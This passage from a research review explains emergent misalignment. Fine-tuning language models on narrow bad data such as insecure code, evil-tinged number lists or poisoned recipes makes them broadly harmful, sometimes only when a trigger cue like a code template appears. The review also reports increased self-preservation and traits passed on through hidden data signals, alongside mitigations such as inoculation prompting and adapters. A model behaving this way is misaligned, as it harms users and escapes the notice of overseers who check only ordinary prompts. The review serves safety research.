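- Answers that comply with harmful requests, which is a common way to remove a model's safeguards.
- The same insecure code, but with users who ask for it, for example to teach a class about security.

None of these controls produced similar behaviour on the standard questions. The third is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intention implied by the examples matters, not just their content.

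Training GPT-4o on lists of numbers instead of code also produced the effect. To make the lists, the researchers told a model to be evil and misaligned, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and then deleted the instruction from the data. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. After training, GPT-4o gave harmful answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data.

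### Three readings of the result

The model could have learned to write insecure code, learned to behave badly in general, or lost some of its earlier safety training. After pretraining, companies usually train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and further training can weaken this behaviour. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| What changed | Answers to ordinary questions | Requests for help with something harmful |
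|---|---|---|
| The model writes insecure code | harmless | refuses |
| The model behaves badly in general | often harmful | probably helps |
| The model lost its safety training | mostly harmless | helps |

None of the rows fits completely. The models trained on insecure code often gave harmful answers to ordinary questions but usually still refused explicit harmful requests. The models trained to comply with harmful requests did the reverse. This is good evidence that emergent misalignment is more than a loss of safeguards, but "behaves badly in general" is also too simple a description.

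Two further experiments count against the third reading. In one, Betley and colleagues took a base model, which has had pretraining but no safety training to lose, and fine-tuned it on insecure code. It then gave harmful answers at a high rate. The exact rate is hard to interpret because the model answered everything with code. The researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where a line of code that displays "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or broader misbehaviour.

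The second experiment avoids that problem. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers in only a few narrow areas. After the researchers fine-tuned it on incorrect advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance, it became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version given the same fine-tuning.

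### Personas learned from text

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that became more active after training on incorrect answers. They then tested whether strengthening each feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and whether weakening it improved the fine-tuned models.

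The feature with the most control responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm and satire. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because imitating them makes bad advice more likely. The model then imitates their other behaviour too.

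Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for incorrect answers. The reward is a single number, so the model had no malicious text to copy, but it still became misaligned. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers harmful. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features come from pretraining, though it doesn't show that removing the stories would prevent emergent misalignment.

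Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed a more general version of this idea, the Persona Selection Model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the view that pretraining gives a model a range of possible personas, and that later training changes how likely each one is to be the assistant.

Applying Bayes's rule to invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose an ordinary helpful assistant is initially 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and a million times as likely as one that is helpful in everything except code. The last two each write insecure code 80% of the time, and the ordinary assistant does so 1% of the time.

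| Insecure examples seen | Odds of malicious to ordinary | Odds of malicious to bad only at code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 6.4 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 3 | 512 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

The examples quickly rule out the ordinary assistant, but they can't distinguish between the other two. The model learns the broad lesson because the malicious character is more familiar from pretraining. This also explains the third control. If a teacher asks for insecure code, a helpful assistant is as likely to provide it as a malicious one, so the examples barely change the odds.

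### Looking for a narrower solution

If several settings of the weights fit the fine-tuning data, a different training procedure might find one that keeps the bad behaviour within its original subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a setting by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning schedules. Some schedules steadily reduced the size of the weight updates during training, while others repeatedly raised and lowered it.

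In most of their experiments, models that fitted the narrow data better also behaved worse in general. The researchers looked for exceptions, which were pairs of runs where one had both a lower training error and a better alignment score. The largest difference in alignment score within such a pair was 14.4 points out of 100 when they used 24 questions about harmful subjects, but only 1.5 points when they used 320, so the apparent exceptions were probably noise. None of the schedules led to a clearly better solution.

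This null result covers one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to search. Many of the training curves were very similar, so the runs may all have reached the same solution. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a narrow solution is harder to reach than a general one by measures of efficiency and stability. The broad lesson may therefore be more available than the narrow one, just as the digit was more available to networks than the vehicle.

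Zhang and colleagues also asked why some questions bring out more harmful answers than others. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read each question before fine-tuning, and used this to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation. Fine-tuning also tended to have similar effects on questions and training prompts that had produced similar activity. Where the lesson spreads therefore depends partly on earlier training and partly on the fine-tuning data, since different datasets gave the same model different patterns of harm.

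One of their results fits the third reading better than the others do. They collected people's answers to chemistry questions from a public website and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted ones. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Good chemistry answers contain no sign of a malicious character, so part of the change may come from weakening earlier training, though this can't explain the whole effect.

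### Measuring spillover between 24 traits

Emergent misalignment is a single dramatic case, and researchers found it by accident. Hunter and colleagues measured more systematically how a change in one trait affects others. Their 24 traits included honesty, power-seeking, agreeableness, caring about animals and claiming to be sentient. They induced each trait in four ways:

- A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, told the model to show the trait.
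- Eight examples in the prompt demonstrated it.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on 50 such examples.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that showed the trait.

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method was suitable for all three. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 on the trait in question.

The researchers define **spillover** as the change in trait B after inducing trait A:

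S(A → B) = score of B afterwards − score of B beforehand.

To calculate these scores, they convert each judgement s into a proportion q = (s + 0.5)/101, then average ln(q/(1 − q)) over the test questions and divide the result by the standard deviation for that trait. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, where a small change in points can be a large change in behaviour. For example, with a standard deviation of 2, a rise from 50 to 90 points counts as 1.08 units, and a rise from 90 to 99 counts as 1.02.

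They excluded 24 of the 240 main runs because the intended trait had barely changed, and added 21 successful runs that trained a model towards the opposite of a trait. In the median run of these 237, the other traits changed on average 0.27 times as much as the intended one, ignoring direction. So if training raises honesty by two units, the other traits typically move by an average of about half a unit.

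Some of these changes are unwelcome, and a developer who checked only the intended trait would miss them. In all three models, fine-tuning on claims of sentience increased self-preservation, by 1.10 units on average. Fine-tuning on cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 units.

### What predicts the spillover

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways to predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the prediction ranks all the effects correctly and 0 means it is no help.

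| Prediction based on | Correlation with observed spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt on the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data that target no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
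| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

The best practical way to predict how training will change a model's traits is to run the same training on another model first. Using a system prompt instead takes much less compute and is still fairly informative. However, predicting that each trait will change by its average amount, which Hunter and colleagues call **drift**, works as well as the system prompt and uses no information about the trait being trained. Some of the agreement between models may also come from shared drift, or from accidental cues in the examples, since all three models trained on the same ones.

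In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model more like the base model. Whatever trait the researchers targeted, the model tended to care less about the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim sentience more often. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the trained one. This supports a weaker version of the third reading, because fine-tuning can partly undo earlier training as well as teach new behaviour.

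Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts from descriptions of the traits and tests, without seeing any results. Hunter and colleagues gave it a different theory in each of several conditions. One theory was that training picks the simplest feature that fits the data, and another was the persona account. None of the theories clearly improved its forecasts over those it made without one. A general preference for simple features is hard to turn into a forecast unless we know which features are simple for the model being trained.

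These correlations come from one run for each combination of trait, method and model. Some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are also related by definition, so some of the measured spillover is expected.

### Results that strain the persona account

Parts of Hunter and colleagues' data support the persona account. The traits tended to change together in three groups, which were similar in all three models. Narcissism, for example, changed with power-seeking and claims of superintelligence, which is roughly what we would expect if training shifts the model between recognisable characters.

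Other results are harder to explain. Fine-tuning on cooperation lowered agreeableness by 0.52 units and raised punitiveness by 0.62, although agreeableness should have risen if the training had selected a cooperative character. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 units, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. A single set of characters with fixed traits would make these effects more symmetrical.

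The method also mattered more than the account suggests. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could have quite different side effects even when they targeted the same trait in the same model. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, examples in a prompt predicted the effects of fine-tuning well, with a correlation of 0.67, but on the instruction-trained version the correlation was only 0.16. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the Persona Selection Model points in the right direction but is far from complete. This seems fair, since the target persona alone leaves much of the result unexplained.

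In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate number sequences, removed those containing numbers with known negative associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. A character learned from stories about villains explains why training on insecure code or the number 666 might cause misalignment, but it doesn't obviously explain why the remaining numbers would.

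### Adding good examples

A simple way to prevent a broad lesson is to include examples that contradict it. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code and found mild misalignment only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. For incorrect health advice, 25% was enough. They could also repair a misaligned model by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, which left 0.1% of its answers harmful. A similar amount of good health advice left 0.5% harmful.

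These figures come from questions unlike the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the model the usual questions with and without a system prompt telling it to write its answer inside a template for Python code.

| Model and share of insecure code | Harmful answers, usual questions | Harmful answers, with code template |
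|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The ordinary conversations are evidence against the rule "behave badly everywhere", but not against "behave badly when the prompt looks like a coding task". The second rule is still broader than "write insecure code", since fitting the training data didn't require harmful opinions in a code template. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code also left some misalignment, which appeared only when the prompt resembled a coding task.

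The cue can be a subject instead of a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful.

Dubiński and colleagues also re-examine one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching looked safe on the standard questions, but it gave harmful answers when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose. The stated purpose had therefore limited the harmful behaviour to certain contexts rather than preventing it. The standard questions couldn't reveal this because they didn't mention education.

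### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train a model with a system prompt that requests an unwanted trait, then remove the prompt when people use the model. In their simplest test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 was trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish". Once the prompt was removed, it often used capitals but still answered new questions in English.

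Their explanation is that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. For example, in the two-class case, the cross-entropy gradient has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. If the model would choose Spanish 1% of the time without the prompt and 95% with it, the prompt reduces the gradient towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so training still pushes the model to learn them.

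The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets when the prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the models still learned the narrow task. One dataset contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Without the method, training on it had made the model misaligned, even though none of the answers in it were harmful.

A prompt that described the flaws in the code worked, but a similar prompt that left them out didn't. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice uses capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, which supports their explanation. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than asking for capitals, and the reason is unclear.

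After inoculation, a model can also still show the trait when a cue triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the one used in training brought the misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but remained when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that inoculation prompting also requires a prompt that can produce the trait. A model that refuses to write hate speech will refuse the inoculation prompt too, so the prompt can't make hate speech in the training data less surprising. In their test, inoculation prompting failed to suppress hate speech.

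### Removing concepts and adding temporary weights

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach and stops the network from using an unwanted concept during training. If the network's activity is a list of numbers **a**, and a direction **v** of length 1 represents the concept, the method replaces **a** with

**a** − (**a** · **v**)**v**.

If the activity were just two numbers, (3, 4), removing a concept in the direction (1, 0) would leave (0, 4). The concept then no longer affects the output, so strengthening it can't reduce the training error. In practice, the method removes several directions at once, and someone has to identify them first.

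Riché and colleagues compared this method with inoculation prompting and three other approaches across nine tasks and five model families. Each task combined a trait the model should learn with one it shouldn't. One alternative, preventative steering, adds activity in the direction of the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Another, KL regularisation, penalises changes in the model's answers to neutral text.

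The fifth approach, their own, replaces the prompt with an **inoculation adapter**, a small set of extra weights that they first train to produce the unwanted trait. They keep these weights attached and fixed while a second set learns the task, then discard the first set. This works even for behaviour that no prompt can produce. In one test, the training answers were in French, but a cipher had changed the letters of every word. Models with inoculation adapters still learned to answer in French, without reliably learning the cipher.

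On average, concept ablation and KL regularisation gave a worse balance between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than the best alternatives. Concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting in the three tasks where a prompt couldn't produce the unwanted trait, but inoculation adapters did well in all three. Results varied a lot between tasks, and Riché and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is too large to say how much better their method is overall.

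The basic adapter left fewer and weaker hidden cues than inoculation prompting, but it also suppressed more of the wanted trait. A version that adjusted the strength of both sets of weights preserved more of the wanted trait, but left more hidden cues that could bring back the unwanted trait.
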